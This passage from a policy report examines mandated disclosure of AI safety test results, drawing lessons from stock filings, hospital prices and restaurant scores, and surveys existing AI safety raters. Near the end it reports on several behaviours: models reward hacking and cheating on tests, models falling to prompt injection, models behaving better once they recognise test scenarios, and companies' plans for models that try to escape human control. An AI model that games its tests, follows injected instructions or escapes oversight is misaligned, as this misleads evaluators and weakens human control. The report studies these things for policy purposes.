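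Testers wouldn't have to rerun anything, because the models have already produced the answers. The main objection is contamination. Once questions are public, developers may train models on them, even by accident, and later scores will partly measure memory. According to the proposal, publication also helps developers filter known questions out of their training data. Testers could also hold some questions back, verify who receives them, or publish them after a delay. This answer is good enough for a mathematics or coding benchmark, because at worst the test stops being useful and somebody has to write another.

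Publishing the questions and answers from safety tests can be dangerous. A question about modifying a virus may reveal something useful, but a capable model's correct answer reveals much more, so the strongest models' answers would be the most dangerous part of a release. Successful jailbreaks can be reused as attacks until the developer fixes them, so it helps to delay their publication. Delay doesn't make instructions for producing a pathogen any safer to publish.

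Publication can also spoil tests of behaviour. A model that has seen Anthropic's sandbox scenarios in its training data might recognise them and behave better than it would elsewhere. Government testers already withhold material for similar reasons. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that keeps its test data hidden from models before they are tested.

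### Tiered access

Developers can still publish some information about a dangerous test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that blacks out the pathogen's name and the genetic details but shows that the question calls for a step-by-step laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test. A developer that withholds more can still earn STREAM's points if an independent body vouches for the details.

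Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, developed this idea into three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

- **Public:** the researchers release everything needed to rerun the test.
- **Controlled:** confidential reviewers or approved auditors see the sensitive material, and the public gets a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers saw.
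- **Restricted:** nobody outside can see the material, so the researchers must explain why and can't use the result to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

Reviewers would check each choice of tier, because researchers might otherwise label an embarrassing result as hazardous. The rule for restricted results would also work for ratings. A rater could note that a company had run a secret test but give the company no credit for passing. Developers may accept some form of tiering, since their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has drafted a version for biology in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

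The controlled tier depends on having enough reviewers with security clearance, expertise and time. Without them, "controlled" would become a respectable name for "secret".

A public record can still refer to a file that the public can't see. Every Eval Ever records can include a checksum, a short code that is computed from the item-level file and changes if anyone alters that file. A developer could publish the checksum and the number of questions but give the file only to reviewers, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since publication.

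### Why a common format isn't enough

Batzner and colleagues tested how far their schema could explain conflicting results. They reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with those published by HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. On one benchmark, HELM's published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced text that scored low but above zero. The common format made the mismatch easy to find, but the researchers concede that such records can't always identify the cause. On a test of compliance with dangerous requests, blank answers would make a model look perfectly safe, because zero is the best possible score.

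Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score every model's answers the same way, but to choose prompts to suit the test's purpose. A tester studying how models respond to a particular prompt should hold it constant, while one measuring the most each model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model. A rater who compared only records with matching prompts could therefore discard the best evidence about dangerous capabilities.

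Results lose some of their context again when they reach the sites where people choose models. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores to the model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those pages require only the benchmark, the task and the score, although each copied score links back to its full record. The tool also flags any score that conflicts with one already on the page. It supports four benchmarks so far, none of which tests safety.

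### The minimum fields for a mandate

Some researchers have tried to keep the list of required details very short. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes three core disclosures for academic papers: the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether the model used reasoning, meaning extended working before its answer. These would take about two sentences. A safety mandate needs more, because safeguards and elicitation can change a result completely. Taken together, Every Eval Ever, STREAM and the problems above suggest this minimum:

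- who ran the test, when, and their relationship to the developer
- the exact model version and how the tester accessed it
- the safeguards active during the test
- the test's name, version, answer format and number of items, and any changes to the standard version
- the evaluation software and settings, including reasoning, tools, and limits on length and attempts
- the elicitation methods, and whether the aim was to find the model's best or its typical performance
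- the score, what it measures, whether higher is better, the number of runs and the uncertainty
- a human or other baseline, or the reason for not having one
- the score that would have indicated danger, and when the developer chose it
- the location of the item-level data, who can see them, and the reason for withholding any of them

Developers should also have to distinguish "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld". A blank could mean any of these, and a rater would want to treat a company that refuses to name its safeguards differently from one whose test had no human baseline.

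Safeguards and elicitation are the hardest fields to standardise because months of work on a model can't be summarised in a drop-down menu. A short list of categories with room for an explanation would let software sort the records and an expert check the difficult cases. Developers could complete most of the list with little extra work because they need the same details to run the test.

### Who could maintain the schema

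The FRONTIER Act's power over formats would allow an agency to maintain the list, and NIST would be the obvious candidate in the United States. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 with a section on analysing and reporting results. The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, but NIST says it expects to write other guides.

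The International Network could help stop national formats from diverging, although its members would have to agree. Its current guide leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and behavioural tendencies, whose results are among those raters most need. STREAM doesn't cover these tests either, so whoever takes on the schema will have to write new fields for them.

The EvalEval Coalition already has a working schema and rules for changing it. Anyone can propose a change, the community discusses it in public, and the maintainers make the decision and record any dissent. Nobody can edit a record after the repository accepts it. A correction goes into a new record, and the old one stays with a note pointing to its replacement. Keeping the old record would suit a legal disclosure regime, because an investigator could see what a company first reported and when it changed its account.

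But the coalition relies on voluntary contributions and has no public duty to continue. Contributors to Every Eval Ever also include researchers at Meta and IBM, which develop models themselves. A regulator could adopt a particular version of the schema by rule, with the safety fields added, and leave the coalition to maintain the software that converts test logs into records. The regulator would then control what companies must disclose, even if the coalition's priorities changed.

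## Whether mandated disclosure brings intermediaries into being

Even if a regulator adopts a good schema for safety results, nobody may build anything with them. The best evidence on what might follow comes from other sectors, where mandates often made intermediaries' work cheaper. In US hospital pricing, new firms built businesses on the published files. But some of the best-known intermediaries were in business before the mandates, and the people who used the data were often not the ones legislators had in mind.

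### Why companies don't always disclose unprompted

A mandate would be unnecessary if companies with good results had enough reason to publish on their own. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why they might, in an argument now known as unravelling. Suppose that five developers' models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and that only the developers know the scores. If none of them publishes, customers will expect each model to score the average, 50. The developer with the 90 therefore publishes. Customers now expect only 40 from the remaining four, so the developer with the 70 publishes too, which lowers expectations for the others to 30. The developers with the 50 and the 30 follow for the same reason, and customers can work out that the last silent developer has the worst model.

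The argument that developers will publish results voluntarily holds only if customers know that a developer has a result, notice when it doesn't publish, and treat silence as bad news. Publishing must also be easy, and lying must be impossible or too risky. AI safety meets few of these conditions. A developer that withholds bioweapons test results for security reasons can give that reason whether its score was excellent or terrible, so customers can't infer much from the silence. Developers also choose their own tests, and customers can't hold a missing result against a company if they don't know that it ran the test.

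A company can also publish a lot without informing many people. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) note in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers sometimes use complex disclosures to obscure the facts, although in other cases the complexity helps to convey them.

American hospitals are a large-scale case in which unravelling didn't happen. According to *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, hospitals historically published little about their prices and regarded the rates they negotiated with insurers as proprietary. A cheap hospital had the same reason to publish as the developer with the 90, but this didn't lead to widespread disclosure. Many insured patients pay a fixed amount whatever the hospital charges, so a low price would have attracted few of them.

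Where unravelling fails, customers need help that an intermediary could sell them. The same failures raise the intermediary's costs, because if customers can't tell whether a developer is lying, a rater has to spend money to find out.

### When a rater can afford to enter

A rater will enter a market when its expected income covers the cost of its work:

R ≥ G + S + C

Here R is the rater's expected yearly income, G is the cost of gathering the data, S is the cost of putting them into a common form, and C is the cost of checking that they are true. Gomez (2020) similarly divides investors' costs into learning that a disclosure exists, extracting the numbers, and combining them into a valuation. The first two roughly match G and S, but the third differs from C because an investor can combine false figures into a valuation without checking them.

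The table below applies the condition to an imaginary rater that covers ten frontier developers and expects forty customers to pay $50,000 a year each. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly amount | No mandate | Mandate for prose reports | Mandate for fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (G) | $400,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Standardising (S) | $600,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Checking (C) | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
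| Total cost | $2,500,000 | $2,150,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Income (R) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$500,000 | −$150,000 | +$300,000 |

A duty to publish makes evaluation results easier to gather because raters no longer have to request them from developers or search for them. Fixed fields make the results easier to standardise. Neither makes them easier to check, because a developer can put a false number in a structured file as easily as in a PDF. A legislature could reduce the work of checking by requiring audits or punishing false statements, but it would have to do so separately from the duty to publish.

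With fixed fields, a comparison tool that doesn't check its data would cost only $200,000 and could break even with four customers, while a rater that does check would need 34. A mandate on its own is therefore most likely to attract intermediaries that republish developers' results without testing them.

If the data become easy to process, the rater's income may also fall, because some customers will process the data in-house or a rival may give the data away. In the fixed-fields column, the rater would lose money if seven of its forty customers left. Economists call it crowding in when cheaper data lead outsiders to produce more analysis, and crowding out when free data make their analysis less valuable.

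### Company accounts go online

The best test of these two effects comes from the US stock market. Companies had long filed their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on paper. Investors could read them in one of three reference rooms or pay a data vendor for access. One vendor, Dialog, charged $84 an hour plus $1 a page, so Ford's 1994 annual report cost $145 in page charges alone.

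Between April 1993 and May 1996, the SEC moved companies onto an electronic filing system, EDGAR, in ten groups. It originally planned to let the public read the filings only at terminals in its reference rooms. The filings became free online in January 1994 because the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, paid for New York University to host them. The companies' duty to publish stayed the same, so EDGAR mainly made what they published easier to gather.

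Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, used the staggered start to study stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors. They report that the SEC considered company size but otherwise assigned companies to the groups at random. They matched 2,158 companies that had just gone online with 2,158 similar ones that hadn't. The average number of analysts covering a company fell by 0.16, or 7%, in the quarter it joined. The remaining analysts made less optimistic forecasts, and their average error on next-quarter earnings fell by 24%.

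The researchers argue that EDGAR let ordinary investors check analysts' work against company filings. Analysts' costs probably changed little, since many brokerages already subscribed to a data vendor. On this account, EDGAR made analysts' work less valuable without making it much cheaper to do, and some analysts dropped out.

Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, studied the same ten groups and found the opposite. The average company gained 0.223 analysts, about 9% of the average of 2.489. Both studies found that forecasts became more accurate after EDGAR. Gao and Huang also found that share prices responded more strongly to analysts' revisions, a sign that investors paid attention to them, whereas Chang and his co-authors found a weaker response.

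Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. The companies that Chang and his co-authors studied were small, with an average market value of $199 million, compared with $861 million for the average listed company. But Gao and Huang still found an increase in coverage when they built a matched sample, and when they counted the first four groups as online only from January 1994. Chang and his co-authors still reported a fall in the version they published in 2023. Until someone reconciles the two results, EDGAR is good evidence that cheaper access changes what intermediaries do, but not that it brings in more of them.

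EDGAR didn't create these intermediaries. Brokerages already employed analysts, and Dialog and its competitor Mead Data Central already sold the filings. The clearest gains went to people who had found the filings hardest to get. Gao and Huang found that individual investors' trades became better predictors of share prices, and the improvement came mainly from the 12% of investors in their sample who used the internet.

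Chang and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts became less optimistic while their recommendations to buy or sell became more favourable. The researchers suggest that analysts who wanted to please company managers shifted their flattery to recommendations because these, unlike forecasts, can't later be proved wrong. An AI rater could similarly score published test results strictly but give generous marks for something vague like "safety culture".

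### Tagging the numbers

Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC phased in a requirement for companies to tag each figure in their accounts in a machine-readable language called XBRL, starting with the largest companies. A tag identifies a number as, for instance, revenue or debt, so software can find the same item in thousands of reports.

The change could save a lot of time. CFA Institute's *Data and Technology* (2018), from a professional body for investment analysts, describes a research newsletter that needed seven numbers from each of 500 companies' reports. Two analysts took about 80 hours to collect them by hand, while one person using XBRL could do it in a day. The estimate comes from XBRL US, which promotes the standard, but it is plausible for such repetitive work.

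New firms, including Calcbench and idaciti, built tools on the tagged data. CFA Institute (2017) reported that, according to Ghai of Calcbench, 80% of searches on the company's platform were for small and medium-sized companies, and noted that some of these might otherwise be uneconomical to analyse. Lower costs may therefore have extended analysis to companies that intermediaries had ignored, although Calcbench isn't a neutral source on its own users.

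The early data were poor, however. *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) cites a comparison of the first XBRL filings with the published accounts, which found errors in about a quarter of the filings, with an average of seven errors each. Companies could also invent their own tags when no standard one fitted, but another study found that 40% of the invented tags it examined duplicated existing ones.

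Many users decided that the free data weren't worth the trouble. Harris and Morsfield had supported XBRL early on, but in *An Evaluation of the Current State and Future of XBRL* (2012) they concluded that it had delivered less than promised. Fewer than 10% of the investors and analysts in their sample took tagged data directly from the SEC. Harris told *CFO*, a magazine for finance executives, that people who tried the data tended to find so many errors that they returned to their old vendors. The format had made the numbers cheaper to standardise, but users had to spend some of the savings on checking them.

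XBRL seems to have helped professional investors with modest resources the most. Bhattacharya and his co-authors compared how large and small investment institutions traded around annual reports before and after tagging began. The small institutions' trading volume, speed of response and skill at picking stocks rose more than the large ones' did, perhaps because several large institutions already had software that did the same job. The comparison with large institutions makes this reasonable evidence about who benefited from the format, but it can't show whether the format brought new intermediaries into the market.

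### Hospital prices and the firms that clean them

Since January 2021, a federal rule has required American hospitals to post a machine-readable file of their prices, including list prices, cash prices, and the prices negotiated with each insurer. In its guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the rule, anticipated that the data would reach patients partly through intermediaries such as comparison tools and apps.

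The company Turquoise Health launched in December 2020, just before the rule took effect, and began collecting the files. The American Hospital Association reported that by early 2024 the company had counted 5,763 hospitals with files online, nearly three times as many as in early 2021 (AHA, 2024).

GAO interviewed 16 organisations that used hospitals' price data or represented users, and many complained that every hospital arranged its file differently. Some hospitals put prices in columns where others used rows. Some left out the billing codes that identify a treatment, and a few listed knee replacements at over $1 million. Even correct prices could be hard to compare, because one hospital might charge by the day and another for the whole stay.

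GAO's interviewees said that insurers, employers and researchers relied on data vendors to make hospital prices comparable. One vendor used outside data on the average length of a stay to convert daily charges into figures comparable with the price of a whole treatment. Raters can't yet convert results between AI companies' safety tests in this way.

CMS didn't require a standard template until July 2024. Severn (2022), in *CMS releases recommended schemas for hospital MRFs*, writes that Turquoise Health, which he co-founded, had been collecting files from more than 6,000 hospitals since January 2021 without one. Turquoise therefore didn't need a common format to enter the market. The inconsistent formats raised its costs, but they also gave customers a reason to pay someone else to process the files.

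The free patient search tool earned nothing. According to VatorNews, the company made its money mainly by licensing data to insurers and hospitals, which wanted to know the going rate before they negotiated with each other. Drug and device makers, consultants and benefits advisers also used the data. The company had more than 160 client organisations when it raised $30 million from investors.

The market has changed since the template arrived. Trilliant Health (2026), a healthcare analytics firm, found that 90.3% of hospital files fitted the latest official schema, and it now gives away a dataset of 7.2 billion negotiated prices. MedCity News' *Turquoise Health Snags $40M to Simplify Healthcare Contracts & Payments* (2026) reports that Turquoise raised another $40 million to expand from price data into managing contracts between hospitals and insurers. Turquoise's expansion is consistent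 with crowding out, in which firms move to services that are harder to copy once the basic data are free, but it could also be the ordinary growth of a successful company.

### Published prices that patients rarely use

The rule also required hospitals to show patients prices for at least 300 services they could plan in advance, such as a colonoscopy. Many of GAO's interviewees said patients rarely looked at these prices. Patients tended to follow their doctor's referral or care more about quality than price. Insured patients also couldn't learn from a price list what they would pay, since that depended on their plan.

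Turquoise Health's *Public Comment CMS-1850-P* (2026) similarly observes that patients use an estimate tool or ask their insurer rather than download price files from hospital websites. Legislators who want AI safety data to help the public should expect the public to behave much the same way, and should judge a mandate partly by whether it helps the professionals who advise the public or buy on its behalf.

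Even professionals had made limited use of the files before 2024. Some insurers found that they were paying much more than their competitors and used this in negotiations, but problems with the data prevented systematic use. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted in 2022 that price transparency would bring only "very small" price reductions, mainly because many hospitals have enough market power to resist. Trilliant's chief executive, Hal Andrews, argues that prices are useless unless an employer, insurer or patient makes a different decision because of them. He was arguing against further reporting rules, but his point applies to any disclosure regime.

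Enforcement dealt mostly with missing data. From 2021 to 2023, CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals, took action against 1,287 and fined 14 of them more than $4 million in total. It checked whether the required fields were present, but had no assurance that the prices were complete and accurate. Hospitals must now affirm that their files are accurate, although some interviewees told GAO that this requirement was too weak.

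In comments to the agency, Turquoise Health complained that the rules didn't explicitly define "accurate", so various parties were inventing their own definitions. Turquoise Health (2025) reports that it has also begun to publish scores for insurers' files. The company started as an intermediary that collected disclosures and now rates their quality. An AI comparison tool could do the same before trying to rate the models themselves.

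The template also left a gap for complicated payment terms. Turquoise reports that hospitals still describe them in free text and put the same kind of term in different notes fields, and that some leave it out altogether. Every Eval Ever has no safeguards field, which could cause the same confusion in AI.

GAO had no comparison group, and it chose its interviewees for their knowledge, so their views may not be typical. But the evidence linking the mandate to Turquoise goes beyond timing, because the company built its original product from files that hospitals had kept private until the rule made them publish. Without the rule, investors might have funded some other price-comparison business, but Turquoise could not have built that product.

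### Restaurant scores that diners could finally see

Yelp, a restaurant review site running since 2004, is an example of an existing intermediary that started using public data. San Francisco's health department inspects restaurants and scores them out of 100. The scores were already on the city's website, but people don't usually go there to order food, as the blog post *Dai and Luca (2018) on Restaurant Hygiene Scores* (2020) points out. In January 2013, Yelp began showing the scores on its own pages. It added Louisville's scores that August, according to Food Safety News' *Yelp Starting to Post Restaurant Health-Inspection Scores*.

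For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with Yelp and the city to measure the effect. The team matched inspection results for roughly 4,000 restaurants with Yelp's records, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*, whose author worked on the project. Dai and Luca then compared low-scoring restaurants with higher-scoring ones before and after the scores appeared, and found that signs that users intended to buy from the low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp later added a prominent alert for the worst restaurants (the bottom 5%, according to HeraldNet's *Yelp plans to highlight restaurants with poor safety ratings*), and diners responded even more strongly.

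The comparison group makes this good evidence that diners use safety scores if they see them while choosing where to eat. It isn't evidence that publication creates intermediaries, because Yelp already had an audience and an advertising business and could add the scores at little cost. Taxpayers had already paid for city inspectors to visit the restaurants and put the results on a common scale, whereas the imaginary AI rater would have to pay for its own checking.

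Hugging Face's model pages could play Yelp's role in AI, but no public inspector yet supplies a safety score for every model.

### Factory emissions and a charity's website

The Toxics Release Inventory shows that an intermediary doesn't need paying customers. The US Congress created the inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants must report how many pounds of certain chemicals they release each year, and the government puts the reports in a public database.

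In 1998 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their postcode to see which local plants released the most pollution. The site also weighted chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of mercury does more harm than a pound of ammonia. The charity couldn't have built the local rankings without the Toxics Release Inventory. But the site launched nine years after the inventory's data first became public in 1989, and the spread of the internet probably had as much to do with the timing as the disclosure law did.

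Donations can pay for a rating that no customer would buy, which may suit AI safety, where much of the benefit goes to people who never buy a model. Agreeing on a unit also doesn't make companies' numbers accurate. Plants reporting to the inventory often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and any errors in those estimates carry over into a website's rankings of the plants.

### Comparison sites without a disclosure mandate

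British comparison sites show that intermediaries can thrive without a disclosure law to start them off. *Digital comparison tools* (2017), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says they save people time and effort, particularly on household services that are complicated and not very interesting. In a survey for the study, 85% of consumers had used one, according to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *CMA publish study on price comparison services* (2017).

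The energy comparison site uSwitch launched in 2000, soon after households across Great Britain became free to choose their supplier. MoneySuperMarket was comparing financial products online by 1999. The CMA did not order the largest banks to publish machine-readable data about their products until 2017, long after sites had begun comparing credit cards and savings accounts. The order therefore can't have created the financial comparison sites, although it may have helped them later.

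Comparison sites grew because people could switch suppliers and suppliers would pay for new customers. A site typically earns a commission when someone buys through it, so consumers pay nothing directly. This arrangement can distort what the sites offer. *Response to the CMA's final report for its digital comparison tools*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, notes the CMA's concern about certain contracts between suppliers and sites, but also reports that people mainly had positive experiences of the sites.

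The CMA's survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many sites would have existed under different disclosure rules. It does show that a large intermediary industry can form where products have a price, customers can switch, and someone earns money when they switch.

### Which features went with entry

None of this research compares how many new intermediaries appeared in a sector with a mandate and in a similar sector without one. The studies with comparison groups mostly measure something else.

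| Sector | Intermediary | In business before the mandate? | Who paid | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts online | Stock analysts | Yes | Brokerages | Similar companies not yet online |
| Tagged accounts | Calcbench, idaciti | No | Subscribers | Large institutions, for use of the data only |
| Hospital prices | Turquoise Health | No, launched just before | Insurers and hospitals | None |
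| Restaurant hygiene | Yelp | Yes, before it had the city's data | Advertisers | Higher-scoring restaurants, for diners' response only |
| Factory emissions | Scorecard | No | Donors | None |
| UK energy and banking | uSwitch, MoneySuperMarket | Yes, before the 2017 banking order | Suppliers, through commissions | None |

Every successful intermediary had a reasonably stable metric, such as a dollar, a pound of chemical or an inspection score. AI safety still lacks a metric like this. These cases can't prove that one is essential, because no successful intermediary went without it, but the hospital price case suggests how much it helps. Data firms could repair badly arranged files once they knew that every number was meant to be a price.

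The prospect of income seems to have mattered more than a common format in drawing intermediaries in. Turquoise entered while the hospital price files were still disorganized, because insurers and hospitals would pay for the data. Restaurant scores were well organized but stayed on a city website because they had no audience. A common format mostly affected what happened after entry. It made the data useful to smaller institutions and let Trilliant give hospital prices away, which is good for users but makes it harder for a firm to survive by selling the data alone.

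Enforcement probably helped intermediaries grow. Officials estimated that 27% of hospitals fully complied with the price rule in February 2021 and 70% in November 2022. A comparison tool is far more useful when it covers most of a city's hospitals than when it covers a quarter of them. But Turquoise launched before CMS had enforced the rule, so the expectation of data was enough to attract the first entrant.

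AI has fewer companies than these sectors. About 6,000 hospitals post price files, more than any person could read, but a small team could read the reports of the dozen or so companies with frontier AI frameworks, even if each report runs to hundreds of pages. Requiring machine-readable reports would therefore save an AI rater less than it saved hospital data firms, and checking the data would take up more of the rater's budget. Legislators may do more to attract raters that check their data by paying for independent tests, or by requiring audits that raters can rely on, than by perfecting the file format.

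## The AI raters and comparison tools that already exist

AI safety raters predate American disclosure laws. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, were grading frontier developers by July 2025, six months before California's SB 53 took effect, and others have started since. Some raters read what companies publish, some also send companies questions, and some test the models themselves. A disclosure law could help raters who work from documents, but those who test a public model mainly need access to it.

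### Reading what companies publish

SaferAI, based in France, rates frontier AI frameworks. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes its first system, which graded companies out of 5. All of them fell far short of a strong score, which required more than 4. By July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a percentage scale, on which 0% means that the framework doesn't mention a practice.

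*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

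For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the team published a score, quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with its grade can find the exact judgement it disputes. Grading this way takes a lot of reading. A machine-readable format would only partly reduce it, because many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision. Software could find these phrases, but someone would still have to decide how much of a commitment each one is.

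SaferAI scores companies on their commitments, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly because it never wrote down what it does. SB 53 partly addresses the first problem by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks. But Stelling and her co-authors point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes violations harder to prove.

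Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe development practices, graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in 2026 on how ready they were for a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, it used the companies' public material to assess how well they log and monitor their internal systems, whether they halt a system after repeated violations, and whether they use independent auditors. Above all, it looked for a containment plan, prepared in advance, that sets out which permissions to revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down.

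OpenAI did best overall, while Meta and Anthropic got the lowest marks on whether they had published a containment plan. A low mark could mean that a company has no plan or that it has an unpublished one. Google said the report didn't reflect all its safety measures but didn't answer whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, believes companies have a legal reason to stay vague, according to Inc. Russia. If they publish a specific commitment and then break it, someone could sue them for misleading advertising. A rater who rewards specific promises is therefore asking companies to take a risk their lawyers advise against. A law requiring every large developer to publish a containment plan would at least stop the vaguest company from having the advantage.

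*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' safety policies without scoring them. It first appeared in August 2024, which makes it one of the older comparison tools in the field.

### Asking companies to fill the gaps

The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, supplements its reading with a survey. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

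Staff gathered system cards, research papers, news reports and other groups' benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters companies tend not to publish. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey? |
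|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a grade, because it gives the panel more evidence and is one of the 37 indicators. The effect is probably modest, since Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. xAI answered the previous survey but skipped this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the missing answers can't explain the whole fall.

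Through its survey, the institute can publish information that the law keeps from the public. California receives developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally but keeps them confidential. The institute asks companies about internal use and publishes their answers in full, though four of the nine refused to answer.

The institute can't check most of what it learns, and it assumes official reports are truthful. It admits it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It doesn't grade the security measures that protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely reveal them, though a cautious insurer might consider those measures as important as anything in the index.

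Readers can easily mistake the grades for test results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Some indicators also reflect a company's politics more than its practices. One records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That may interest a legislator, but it does little to help a hospital choose a chatbot.

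The Future of Life Institute publishes the index free online. It wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, so they are part of its main audience.

### Running their own tests

Other raters don't need companies to publish or answer anything. Gray Swan, the security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 with 17 tests of leading models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety come from developers' own testing, and that the tracker is meant to collect independent results in one place.

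One of the tests covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. Argon is also a Google model, so a single grade for Google would have hidden the difference between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

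Gray Swan argues that the rate of reward hacking should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent had 50 such chances a day and cheated on 4.1% of them, it would cheat about twice a day. This is only a rough guide, because ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios designed to provide them.

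UA.News reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the conclusions. But Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Nvidia's models were among the worst on both reward hacking and prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have gotten Nvidia a favorable result on either.

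The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tests for similar cheating with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model, with an 11% probability of cheating, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and four OpenAI models cheated less often. The two groups may not have tested the same OpenAI models, but a buyer who saw only one of these lists could think the ranking is more settled than it is.

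Testers can also cover subjects that disclosure laws leave out. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models. In one test, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and for talking points to support it. Models scored higher if they refused and explained why. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so complying with it would not have produced these scores. The tests didn't require a developer's cooperation, so they also produced a score of 50 for DeepSeek, which didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

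Artificial Analysis is best known for ranking what models can do. Its Intelligence Index combines results from several capability tests into one number. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI included the index among the graphs it published to launch GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, but the top models tied at 62 with a more ordinary setting, so the ranking can depend on the setting used.

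Developers have a reason to quote a high intelligence score, because it helps sell the model. This gives capability rankings publicity that safety ratings have to get some other way. So although Artificial Analysis shows that outsiders can build a widely quoted rating without mandated disclosure, it doesn't show that there is enough demand to support a safety rating.

### Raters outside the United States

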